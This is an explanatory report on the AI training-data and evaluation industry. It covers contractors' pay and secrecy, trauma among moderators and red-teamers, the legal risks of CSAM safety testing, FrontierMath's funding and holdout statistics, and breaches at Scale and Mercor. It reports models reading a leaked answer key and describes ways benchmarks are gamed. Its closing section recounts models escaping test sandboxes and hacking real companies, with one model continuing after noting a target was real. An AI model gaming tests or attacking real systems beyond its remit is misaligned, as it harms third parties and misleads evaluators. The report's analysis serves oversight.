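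OpenAI's contract workers are under similar restrictions. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the three who described their work to 404 Media in September 2026 asked to stay anonymous because they were not allowed to speak to the press. Developers have a fair reason to hide that they are the client, since a rival could learn a lot from knowing which skills they are paying to improve. It is harder to see why workers should keep quiet about hours, pay or distressing material. American labour law protects employees who discuss their working conditions with each other, but not independent contractors, which is how these firms usually hire people.

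The monitoring software, Insightful, records work to the second and tracks what workers do on the computer. Mercor may deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. The company says it needs the software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI, because its clients are paying for human judgement. Those aims are reasonable, but the time limits undermine them. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris switched the timer off while reading instructions and kept working unpaid when a task overran, so the record of his hours was wrong. After the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half, a retail specialist switched off the software and asked chatbots for help.

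OpenAI's reviewers are instructed not to tell workers why they suspect them of using AI, because the explanation would help cheats avoid detection. One warning sign is finishing unusually fast, so an honest worker who is quick could lose a project without a chance to answer the evidence.

Workers can also lose projects without being accused of anything. In a WIRED essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. The work interface would disappear, then the Slack channel and the shared documents, with "No warning. No explanation". Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible. A contractor can't always control when its client cancels, but it could promise workers a few days' pay when that happens. The insecurity also affects consent, because people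 who expect to lose their income at any moment will think hard before refusing an upsetting task.

### OpenAI and Sama, 2021–2022

The best-known dispute about this kind of work involves OpenAI and Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages to label so that it could build a filter for toxic text. Some described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in graphic detail, according to the TIME investigation of January 2023 quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023).

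OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Futurism reports that workers usually took home $1.30 to $1.50 an hour, rising to about $2 for those who met every target. Sama told TIME that the $12.50 also covered costs such as buildings and supervisors.

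Workers told TIME that Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. Sama said it offered counselling, meditation and other support. According to BigDATAwire, workers said productivity targets made the counselling hard to use, and two said managers refused them individual sessions and offered only group ones.

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI to collect sexual and violent images. TIME reported that Sama delivered 1,400 images and that its billing document listed some under OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI mentioned illegal categories only in extra instructions, after the work had started. OpenAI said that it never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication, and said it had not opened the files. The public evidence does not show whose account is right. Either way, a written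 list of forbidden categories, agreed before the search began, would probably have prevented the incident.

Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI that month, eight months early. This ended the workers' exposure, but according to TIME, most moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus for explicit material, and others lost their jobs.

Some things have changed since then. Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop all work with sensitive content. A few months later, content moderators and data workers in Nairobi voted to form a union. OpenAI's 2024 paper on red-teaming includes recommendations on testers' welfare. Developers now want much more expert work, and the advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered at least $45 an hour. But better-paid workers may still not know who the client is, and the workers Dzieza interviewed described much of the same pressure as the Kenyan workers,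 such as high targets and little security.

### Psychological harm

Most of the evidence on harm comes from content moderators, who remove illegal and disturbing posts from social media. In 2024 the Kenyan psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya submitted assessments of 144 former Facebook moderators to a court in Nairobi. They had worked for Sama and were among 185 people suing Sama and Meta. Kanyanya diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all 144 and rated it severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases. The moderators had volunteered for assessment as part of the lawsuit, and there was no comparison group, so the figures cannot show how common the disorder is among moderators in general. But most of those assessed had left the job at least a year before, so the diagnoses do suggest that the work can do serious and lasting damage.

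The psychologist Ruth Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed a broader sample of just over 200 moderators. Those more frequently exposed to distressing material reported more psychological distress and more secondary trauma, meaning trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering. Supportive colleagues seemed to reduce the effect. A survey taken at one point in time can't prove that the material caused the distress, but this pattern is what one would expect if it did.

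Much less is known about red-teamers. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which 324 crowdworkers made almost 39,000 attempts to get harmful answers from language models. The researchers warned participants about the content and let them choose their own topics. They also surveyed participants' moods and found that people mostly enjoyed the work. But the survey measured short-term feelings in people who could avoid whatever they found upsetting, so the finding may not hold for somebody who must write as a suicidal child all day, as some of the Cannes workers did.

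Red-teaming may also do a different kind of harm. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Sachin Pendse and colleagues, 2025) points out that a moderator judges what somebody else wrote, while a red-teamer has to play the abuser and draw out the harmful answer. Red-teamers may feel guilty about being good at this. The paper suggests borrowing from actors, who use set routines to leave a disturbing role behind after a performance. This is a sensible idea, but there is little evidence yet that it works for red-teamers.

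The evidence for protective measures is patchy too. In a 2019 trial with Google's content reviewers, turning images grey improved the reviewers' mood, while fully blurring them made the work difficult. Turning images grey is cheap, so firms should probably do it by default. But it doesn't help with text, which is what the Kenyan workers were reading. Limiting how much each person sees looks more promising. A developer can have another model write many of the attacks, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3, and ask people to check only a sample.

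A useful warning would tell workers which kinds of material to expect and roughly how much of each, because "This project may contain sensitive content" could refer to anything from swearing to the torture of children.

### Why a safety test can be a crime

For one kind of material, sexual images of children, the worker also risks prosecution. A tester checking whether an image model's safeguards block these images can find a weakness only if the model produces one, and creating or keeping that image may be a crime.

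American federal law on child sexual abuse images covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, and it has no exception for safety testing. Someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them has a defence to a possession charge, but a tester running thousands of prompts could easily end up with three or more.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has proposed that Congress create a safe harbour for this testing. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* says the aim is to let companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution. Pfefferkorn repeated the call in the New York Times in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming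 of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn wrote that current law does not properly separate well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing.

According to Newser's summary, Pfefferkorn compares the problem with computer security, where the Justice Department waited until 2022, after major hacks, to promise not to charge good-faith researchers. A tester who risks prison would want firmer protection than a policy, which is a good argument for a statute. Congress could limit the protection to approved organisations that keep records and destroy the images, so that offenders could not claim it.

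A recent US ruling on possessing AI-generated images at home offers very little protection to contract workers, who also make images and send them to a client. On 25 August 2026, in *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal appeals court held that the government could not prosecute a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images of children in his own home. The ruling is limited to images that do not depict a particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*. The man also faced charges of producing and distributing images and sending them to a minor, and the trial judge had allowed those three charges to continue, The Independent reported. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, notes that the constitutional protection behind the ruling has no real counterpart in Britain.

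Testing a model may put a company at legal risk, but releasing it untested for fear of that risk may do so too. Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold (2026) warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* that merely providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk.

### Britain's authorised testers

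In Britain it is illegal to create or possess sexual images of children, even if no real child appears in them. English law has a "legitimate reason" defence for possessing such an image but not for making one, and a tester whose prompt succeeds has arguably made one. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says most companies have therefore relied on indirect and imperfect methods. For example, a tester can check whether a model will make sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, then guess whether it could combine the two.

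Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides a way round this. It lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain crimes. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The regulations can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, as the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains, but the minister alone decides on each authorisation after that.

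Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects testers only if they also have the regulations and an authorisation. A developer that started testing relying on the Act alone would be taking a serious legal risk. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, such as developers and charities. AISI is helping to design the conditions, which should prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

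Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that the scheme covers not only images of children but also extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming. Including advice matters for text chatbots, which can give dangerous advice without producing images.

The same Act creates a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force as of late August 2026. The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it is aimed at people who deliberately optimise models for abuse. But a red-teamer might retrain a model to generate abuse images, to see how easily a criminal could do it. Crime investigators, intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom have defences to the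 offence. Other testers would need to rely on section 111.

The wording of the regulations matters to contract workers because the Act refers to "persons who are authorised", and a developer's authorisation may not cover a freelancer who works for its contractor. The regulations should say clearly whether it does. Until then, anyone whose employer asks for such a test should ask to see the authorisation and get written confirmation that it covers them. The scheme permits testing but does not require developers to do it.

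### Workers' faces, voices and old documents

Some projects need data from the workers themselves. Mercor asks applicants to turn on their cameras for an interview with an AI called Melvin, so the company may have a person's face and voice before offering them any work. One of Dzieza's interviewees, an aspiring screenwriter, recorded himself asking a chatbot for a fitness plan while rattling pots and pans in his kitchen. He also gave financial advice by phone to a series of strangers he assumed were other workers.

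Recordings like these may then go to someone like Ernest, a former online tutor who plays conversations at a tenth of their normal speed and marks when each person starts and stops talking. Ernest thinks this helps chatbots converse more naturally, but nobody has told him so. The people speaking may not know what the recordings are for either.

In 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI asked more than 200 of its own staff to film their facial expressions to help train Grok. The consent form gave the company perpetual rights to the recordings, and some staff refused to take part. A worker may be willing to help train a model without giving a company permanent ownership of their likeness. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a face scan or voiceprint, but elsewhere the contract may be a worker's main protection. It should name the uses, set an end date and explain what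 withdrawing consent would achieve, since a developer can delete a recording but cannot easily remove its influence from a trained model. Storing this data is also a risk, as Mercor's breach in 2026 showed.

Another problem is that workers may have no right to share documents from their other jobs. In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and the training-data firm Handshake AI were asking contract workers to upload real work from current or past jobs, such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. OpenAI wanted to compare its models' work with that of professionals. It told workers to remove confidential and personal information first, and suggested a ChatGPT tool to help them do so.

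Removing names does not change who owns a document. In the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs. A financial model could still contain trade secrets after someone has deleted every name and figure that looks sensitive. A consultant who uploads one could break a confidentiality agreement with a former employer, and the developer could face a claim too. It seems unfair to leave this judgement to the worker, who is paid by the hour and probably has no lawyer. A developer that wants real documents could buy them from the companies that own them, or pay people to create realistic ones. Mercor already pays teams of professionals to invent a company and fill it with emails, minutes and forecasts, sometimes a hundred files or more.

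### The contractors' case

Contractors can fairly reply that these jobs are voluntary and that many pay well. Futurism reports that a philosophy PhD with no academic job applied to Mercor for work at $55 an hour, far more than she earned as a cashier and substitute teacher. One worker, Katya, liked her first project and said it felt like having a real job. Stricter rules might simply reduce the work on offer.

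But workers with few alternatives cannot easily refuse. Futurism also cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman in which about 86% of data workers struggled to pay their bills and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance. Their agreement still has value, because poor people are entitled to take unpleasant jobs and it would be patronising to stop them. However, a contractor should not treat a signature as proof that the worker was happy with every task that followed.

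Contractors are also right that safety tests need people. Somebody has to decide which passages describe abuse before a filter can learn to recognise them, and a model that grades other models will repeat its own mistakes. Some of this work will always be unpleasant, but contractors can still describe it honestly in advance.

A contractor could tell applicants what the work involves without naming its client. At least a day before signing, it could send each applicant a page stating the project's general purpose, the categories of material, the expected hours of exposure and the planned use of any recordings. It could also let workers skip a task without losing their place, and pay for counselling during working hours and for some months after the project ends. Some applicants would turn the job down after reading the page, and the contractor would have to pay more to replace them.

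## Commissioned benchmarks and contractors that serve rival developers

In 2024, mathematicians wrote questions for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned the questions and could read most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians did not know this, just as many chat reviewers know little about their client.

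### Who writes, owns and sees the questions

A sponsor, often a developer, pays a research group or data firm to produce a benchmark, and the group or firm recruits experts to write the questions and other experts to check them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that question writers earned $300 to $1,000 per problem and that the benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million in total.

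The contract also has to specify who owns the questions, who may see the answers and who may publish scores. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned, but Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results. Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else. Google can therefore learn Gemini's score from Epoch but has no right to study the problems, while OpenAI can go through most of its own model's mistakes one by one.

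Epoch correctly describes ownership by the client as typical of commissioned work. But unlike a market survey, a benchmark loses value when the client uses it, because a developer's score is harder to believe if the developer has read the answers.

Even expert authors make a lot of mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Secrecy may have made the errors harder to find, since few people could read the solutions, but public benchmarks have errors too. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, and that a check of 138 of its tasks found serious problems in 59.4%.

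### How access raises a score

The crudest way to exploit a benchmark is to train a model on its questions and answers, which is known as contamination. A developer that has only the questions can pay someone to solve them, or write close variants and train on those.

A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 50% on average, and tries them all on a test of 100 questions. Luck will typically move each score by about 5 points. If luck affects each version independently, the highest score will be about 59%. The developer can announce the version that got it and report a score nine points above the model's average, although that version is no better than the other 19.

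Models can also learn the style of a test. FrontierMath requires a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number. A model that has practised on such problems may learn to find the number by experiment and skip the proof. It would then do better on FrontierMath without becoming more useful to a mathematician who needs the proof.

Some commenters on the LessWrong post worried more about real improvements in models than about inflated scores. A developer that can run a hard test whenever it likes can try out many small experimental models and learn which designs work. It would learn much less from a single score for each finished model. Its models would become better at mathematics, so their scores would be accurate. But contributors who had hoped to help the public anticipate dangerous abilities would be dismayed to have helped a developer build them sooner.

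Benchmark answers need protection from the models as well as from their developers. Robinson (2026) reports that in a 2026 test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 found an answer key stored publicly online and read it instead of solving the task.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch then approached several funders for the full version and chose OpenAI, which provided technical expertise as well as money. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because the contract required the company's permission to disclose its involvement. Epoch had asked for permission before the announcement, but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

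That day, a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

According to the LessWrong post of January 2025, Epoch had asked the people who wrote the problems to sign non-disclosure agreements and to keep the problems out of emails and online editors to prevent leaks. Yet one of the companies with the most to gain from seeing the problems had access to them.

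Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized in a reply to the post. "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work," he wrote, adding that Epoch should have made openness with them a non-negotiable part of the deal.

Epoch's two accounts of the contract differ slightly. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later stated that the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The accounts can both be true if Epoch was free to say "an AI company" but not "OpenAI", and Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an unnamed lab. If so, Epoch looks worse, because the contract allowed it to tell every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor, which would have put them on guard.

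Besiroglu also revealed that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only a "verbal agreement". Several commenters told Epoch to get it in writing. One of the mathematicians replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept its word, and developers often train on test data without noticing. That is a fair point, but a written promise would still give Epoch a much stronger legal case if an employee later revealed that OpenAI had broken it. The text should also cover tuning, which a promise not to train does not clearly rule out.

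There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. An OpenAI employee said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and the timing makes this plausible, since OpenAI announced o3 only about six weeks after Epoch announced the benchmark. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the 25% score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it. His point about incentives is hard to accept, because a record score is excellent publicity for a new model. A better reason to believe OpenAI is that outsiders would soon be able to test o3.

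When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%. Several innocent differences could explain the gap between this and OpenAI's own score. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have given its model more computing time, and Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems. The gap shows that a developer's own score may be a poor guide to the product customers will get. Training on the answers would probably have helped the released model too, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI had done this.

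The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* argues that the secrecy does not in itself make FrontierMath a worse test. This seems true of the problems but not of the scores, because readers would have treated the 25% score OpenAI announced in December more cautiously if they had known then that the company had the answers.

### The present rules

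Epoch now promises to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information without waiting for somebody to ask. OpenAI has also commissioned a harder set of problems, known as Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the access rules for that set as they stood before the corrections of June 2026. Together with the terms for the original 300 problems, they were as follows:

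| Problems | Number | Can OpenAI read the questions? | Can OpenAI read the solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, shared part | 250 | Yes | Yes |
| Original set, holdout | 50 | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, shared part | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Tier 4, holdout | 20 | No | No |

The corrected FrontierMath benchmark has 338 problems, 12 of them public. Epoch says beside the results that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has "exclusive access to a subset". This is a good place for the warning because people looking up a score will see it. But the access is unfair to other developers. Even if OpenAI never trains on the problems, it can study ones that its rivals can't, so a narrow win for an OpenAI model is weaker evidence of ability than a narrow win for a rival's.

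### What a holdout set can detect

A holdout set is a group of questions that the evaluator withholds from the developer. If a model does much better on the questions its developer has seen than on the holdout set, the developer may have trained the model on the seen questions.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argues that the original FrontierMath holdout is too weak because OpenAI owns and can read the 50 questions and lacks only the solutions. OpenAI could easily afford to hire mathematicians to solve them, so hiding the solutions protects the test only if OpenAI chooses not to do that. The Tier 4 holdout is better because OpenAI does not receive the questions either. But Epoch has to send those questions to OpenAI's servers whenever it tests an OpenAI model, and OpenAI could keep them unless it has agreed not to. A holdout is therefore most trustworthy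 the first time an evaluator uses it.

Size is also a problem. In this invented example, a model solves 60% of 250 questions that its developer has seen and 48% of 50 that it has not. The gap of 12 points looks damning, but some of it may be luck. The standard error measures how much luck would typically move the gap:

- Seen questions: 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 250 = 0.00096
- Unseen questions: 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 50 = 0.00499
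- Standard error of the gap: √(0.00096 + 0.00499) = 0.077, or about 7.7 points
- Gap divided by standard error: 12 ÷ 7.7 = about 1.6

Researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors, about 15 points here, before they rule out luck. The evaluator in this example could not fairly accuse the developer of cheating, but it could not clear the developer either, because a holdout of 50 questions will miss most cases of modest cheating. Even if cheating had added 15 points to the model's true score on the seen questions, the check would miss it about half the time.

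Increasing the number of unseen questions to about 95 would make a 12-point gap equal to two standard errors. But no number of unseen questions would be enough to reliably detect a 5-point gap here, because chance variation on the 250 seen questions alone contributes a standard error of about 3 points.

The calculation also works only if the two sets are equally hard. An evaluator can make this likely by writing all the questions first and choosing the holdout from them at random. Epoch was still developing its original holdout in January 2025, after OpenAI had received the other problems, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. An evaluator can check for this by testing models from developers that have seen neither set. If those models also score 12 points lower on the holdout, the gap is probably due to harder questions.

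Tier 4 has provided a small check for memorisation. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems at least once, and five of those eight were in the holdout. The model solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had not received and 11% of those it had. The numbers are small, but a model that had memorised the shared solutions should have done better on the shared problems.

The errors that Epoch found in 2026 could provide another check, even without a holdout. If a model gives the same wrong answer as an old answer key, and no natural mistake leads to that answer, the model has probably been exposed to the key.

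A benchmark can also do without an answer key. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose problems for Epoch's newer collection of unsolved problems, and an editorial board judges whether they matter. Epoch includes a problem only if a computer can verify a solution. The answers can't leak because nobody knows them. But few subjects have important open problems that a computer can check, and this approach would not work for questions about how a chatbot should treat a suicidal teenager.

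### Selling the test and the practice material

A data firm can have more complicated interests than OpenAI had in FrontierMath. It may sell training data to several developers and also publish a ranking of their models, so it has an interest in the data it sells, in which models rank highest and in keeping all its customers happy.

虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article about the Chinese data market, describes firms that create a ranking and then sell developers practice material from the same source. The firms also "wash" questions, rewording them so that they look like new training data. The article relies partly on unnamed insiders, so it can't show how common this is. But a firm that controls a respected ranking has an obvious incentive to do it, because it can sell developers a product that almost guarantees them a better place.

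A firm that sells training data and also publishes a benchmark can bias the ranking even if it leaks no questions. Mercor, for example, publishes APEX, a benchmark of professional work. If similar experts write a firm's training examples and its scoring rules, both will reflect the same idea of a good answer, such as how long it should be and how many caveats it needs. A model trained on the firm's data will learn what the firm's graders prefer. Even if everyone involved is honest, that model may then score higher than an equally capable one whose developer bought data elsewhere.

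虎嗅网 reports that large Chinese developers have begun to check each supplier by training a model with and without its data, and to blacklist suppliers whose data don't help. This is a sensible way to catch worthless data, but if a developer measures the improvement on the supplier's own ranking, leaked test questions will make the data look valuable.

Serving rival developers creates a different risk. A contractor that receives a large order for examples of, say, laboratory planning learns what the developer wants its next model to do, perhaps months before release. Its managers will still know this when they meet the developer's competitors.

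### Scale AI after Meta's investment

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta's new "superintelligence" lab. Scale also worked for Meta's direct competitors, which now had to consider whether they were comfortable with a rival owning so much of their supplier.

Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, cites a Reuters report from 13 June that rival labs feared technical and strategic information would leak. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped using Scale because of the conflict of interest. *Top 10 data annotators for AI labs 2026 benchmark*, a blog post from a recruitment software company, says that Scale lost Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI "almost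 overnight".

"Overnight" is probably an exaggeration in OpenAI's case, as the company said at the time that it had been reducing its work with Scale for months before the deal. The customers' reaction is still striking, because nobody had shown that Meta had seen any of their data. Scale said it would remain independent and keep protecting customers' information. That may have been true, but a developer could not verify it, and would have been unlikely to notice if Meta had learned its plans.

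The investment also affects how people should read Scale's research. Its September 2026 comparison of how six models handled harmful requests about computer attacks may be fair. But if a developer owns nearly half of a company that ranks AI models, the company should say so beside the results, just as Epoch states who paid for FrontierMath.

The customers who left still ended up with suppliers that had conflicts. TBPN Digest thought Surge AI, which had already overtaken Scale in revenue, was well placed to pick up the work. Mercor also grew quickly, and both companies serve several developers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's clients and reports that model developers provided about 91% of its $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026. Developers seem willing to share a supplier with their rivals as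 long as no rival owns it.

A firm that depends on many developers has a strong commercial reason to protect all of them, because one proven leak could cost it most of its revenue. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. But Meta, as an owner of Scale, might gain more from a rival's secrets than it would lose if Scale's other customers left.

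### Mercor's Chinese clients

American data firms also sell to Chinese developers. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with them, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as suppliers. The Republican congressman Michael McCaul told King that firms should not get US government contracts while also helping companies the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

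The Information reported on 30 November 2026 that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia in 2027 and was seeking Chinese developers as clients (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

Within days, the founders of two competing data firms, Micro1 and Scale AI, publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Куликова's summary of Forbes's report. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that it had Chinese clients but said they provided less than 1% of its revenue. He denied that Mercor had helped anybody copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

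The critics have an interest in the dispute, since a customer that leaves Mercor may come to them. Foody's figure could still represent a lot of expert work, because Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026, and 1% of that is $20 million. A small sale could also do more damage than a large one if it included something that belonged to another client.

The objection to Mercor's work therefore depends on what it sold. If it paid experts to write new tasks for a Chinese developer, it was doing what it does for every client, and the objection is about national policy, not confidentiality. If it reused tasks that OpenAI or Anthropic had paid for, it may have broken its contracts with them, depending on who owned the tasks. If it supplied answers generated by ChatGPT to train a competing model, OpenAI's terms would probably forbid it. There is no public evidence that Mercor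 did either of the last two. There is also a grey area, because experts who have spent months learning what OpenAI considers a good answer will remember it on their next project, whoever the client is.

### Safeguards in contracts

Developers can reduce these risks by contract, but how consistently they do so probably depends on who makes the purchase. The Information reports that at some AI companies, individual teams or even single researchers make their own deals with data firms, while OpenAI has a central team for this. A central team can insist on the same protections in every contract, whereas a researcher who urgently needs data may accept whatever terms the supplier offers.

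Contractors that serve competing developers usually keep the teams apart. They give each client its own managers, storage and workers, and make people wait before moving from one client to its rival. Law firms and accountants do something similar. Keeping teams apart is harder with freelancers, who often work through several platforms at once. Contractors make it harder still by hiding the client's name, because workers who do not know that two projects serve rival developers cannot avoid carrying ideas from one to the other. A contractor could solve this without naming the clients by telling workers which projects they may not combine.

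A developer can pay for exclusivity, which makes it the only customer for a dataset or a particular group of experts. This costs more because the contractor gives up later sales. Exclusivity can also be harmful for safety test data, because it may stop the contractor from warning other developers about a dangerous prompt. An exclusivity clause should make an exception for such warnings.

Limits on resale are cheaper, but they need careful wording. A clause that only forbids the contractor to sell the same file again would not stop it from rewording the questions and selling them as new. A better clause would cover anything derived from the original tasks, while leaving workers free to use their general skills.

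These promises mean little unless the developer can check them. Audit rights let it inspect who opened its files and what the contractor delivered to other customers. Those customers will not want OpenAI's staff reading their orders, so an independent auditor should do the inspection and report only whether the contractor broke the rules. If OpenAI and Anthropic have such rights over Mercor, they could use them to find out whether the accusations of December 2026 are true.

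A developer can also check for leaks by planting a few invented facts in the data it sends to a contractor. If a rival's chatbot later repeats one of them, the data has probably leaked. The check won't catch a contractor that rewrites everything, but it takes very little effort and doesn't need the contractor's cooperation.

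## When a contractor's systems fail

Audits and planted facts help a developer catch a contractor that misuses its data. But a well-meaning contractor can still leave a folder open to the public or a test machine connected to the internet. If it works for several developers, one mistake can harm all of them. Confidential material may leak, or a test may affect an outside company that never agreed to take part. Either does more damage if nobody reports it promptly.

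### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025, the month Meta invested in Scale AI, Business Insider reported that Scale kept many project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters read thousands of pages across 85 documents about work for clients including Google, Meta and xAI. Some were instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential. Others contained contract workers' private email addresses, and one spreadsheet listed dozens of workers as either good or suspected of cheating.

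Scale said it would investigate, and it switched off public sharing. There was no sign that a rival had read the files, but an open link makes that very hard to rule out. Outsiders could also edit some of the documents, so someone could have changed the rules that workers used to grade a model.

Open links are convenient for a firm with thousands of freelancers who come and go, because nobody has to add or remove accounts. But Scale's use of them put workers as well as clients at risk. It left workers' own details where strangers could find them, even though developers expect these workers to keep even the client's name secret.

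### The Mercor breach

Mercor's breach began in March 2026, when attackers planted malicious code in another organisation's software, LiteLLM, a free tool that companies use to connect their programs to AI models. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The hacking group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and recordings of job interviews. That figure is weak evidence of what the group took, because criminals who want to sell data have reason to exaggerate. If the group did take the recordings, applicants can't replace their exposed faces and voices as they could a stolen password.

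Mercor's clients worried about their training data, which could show a rival how they train their models. WIRED reported in April that Meta had paused all its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training material had leaked, and said the breach did not affect its users' data. Contract workers on Meta's projects could not log hours during the pause, so some may have lost income as well as having their personal data exposed.

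The breach doesn't seem to have put investors off. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, double the figure from nine months earlier. If losing a client as large as Meta does a contractor so little financial harm, developers can't rely on the market to make contractors careful.

An audit of Mercor might not have prevented the breach either, because the weakness came from a tool Mercor had not written. The surest protection would have been to hold less data.

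### Irregular's tests break into real companies

Irregular tests models' hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden information. In 2026, some of Irregular's test machines had a live internet connection, although the models were told there was none. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet and broke into real companies' systems.

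Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Robinson points out that Irregular was not involved in that attack, although eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) counts it among Irregular's incidents.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that six of the runs had led to break-ins at three organisations.

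The most serious break-in involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given a fictional target the same name as a real company's website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on.

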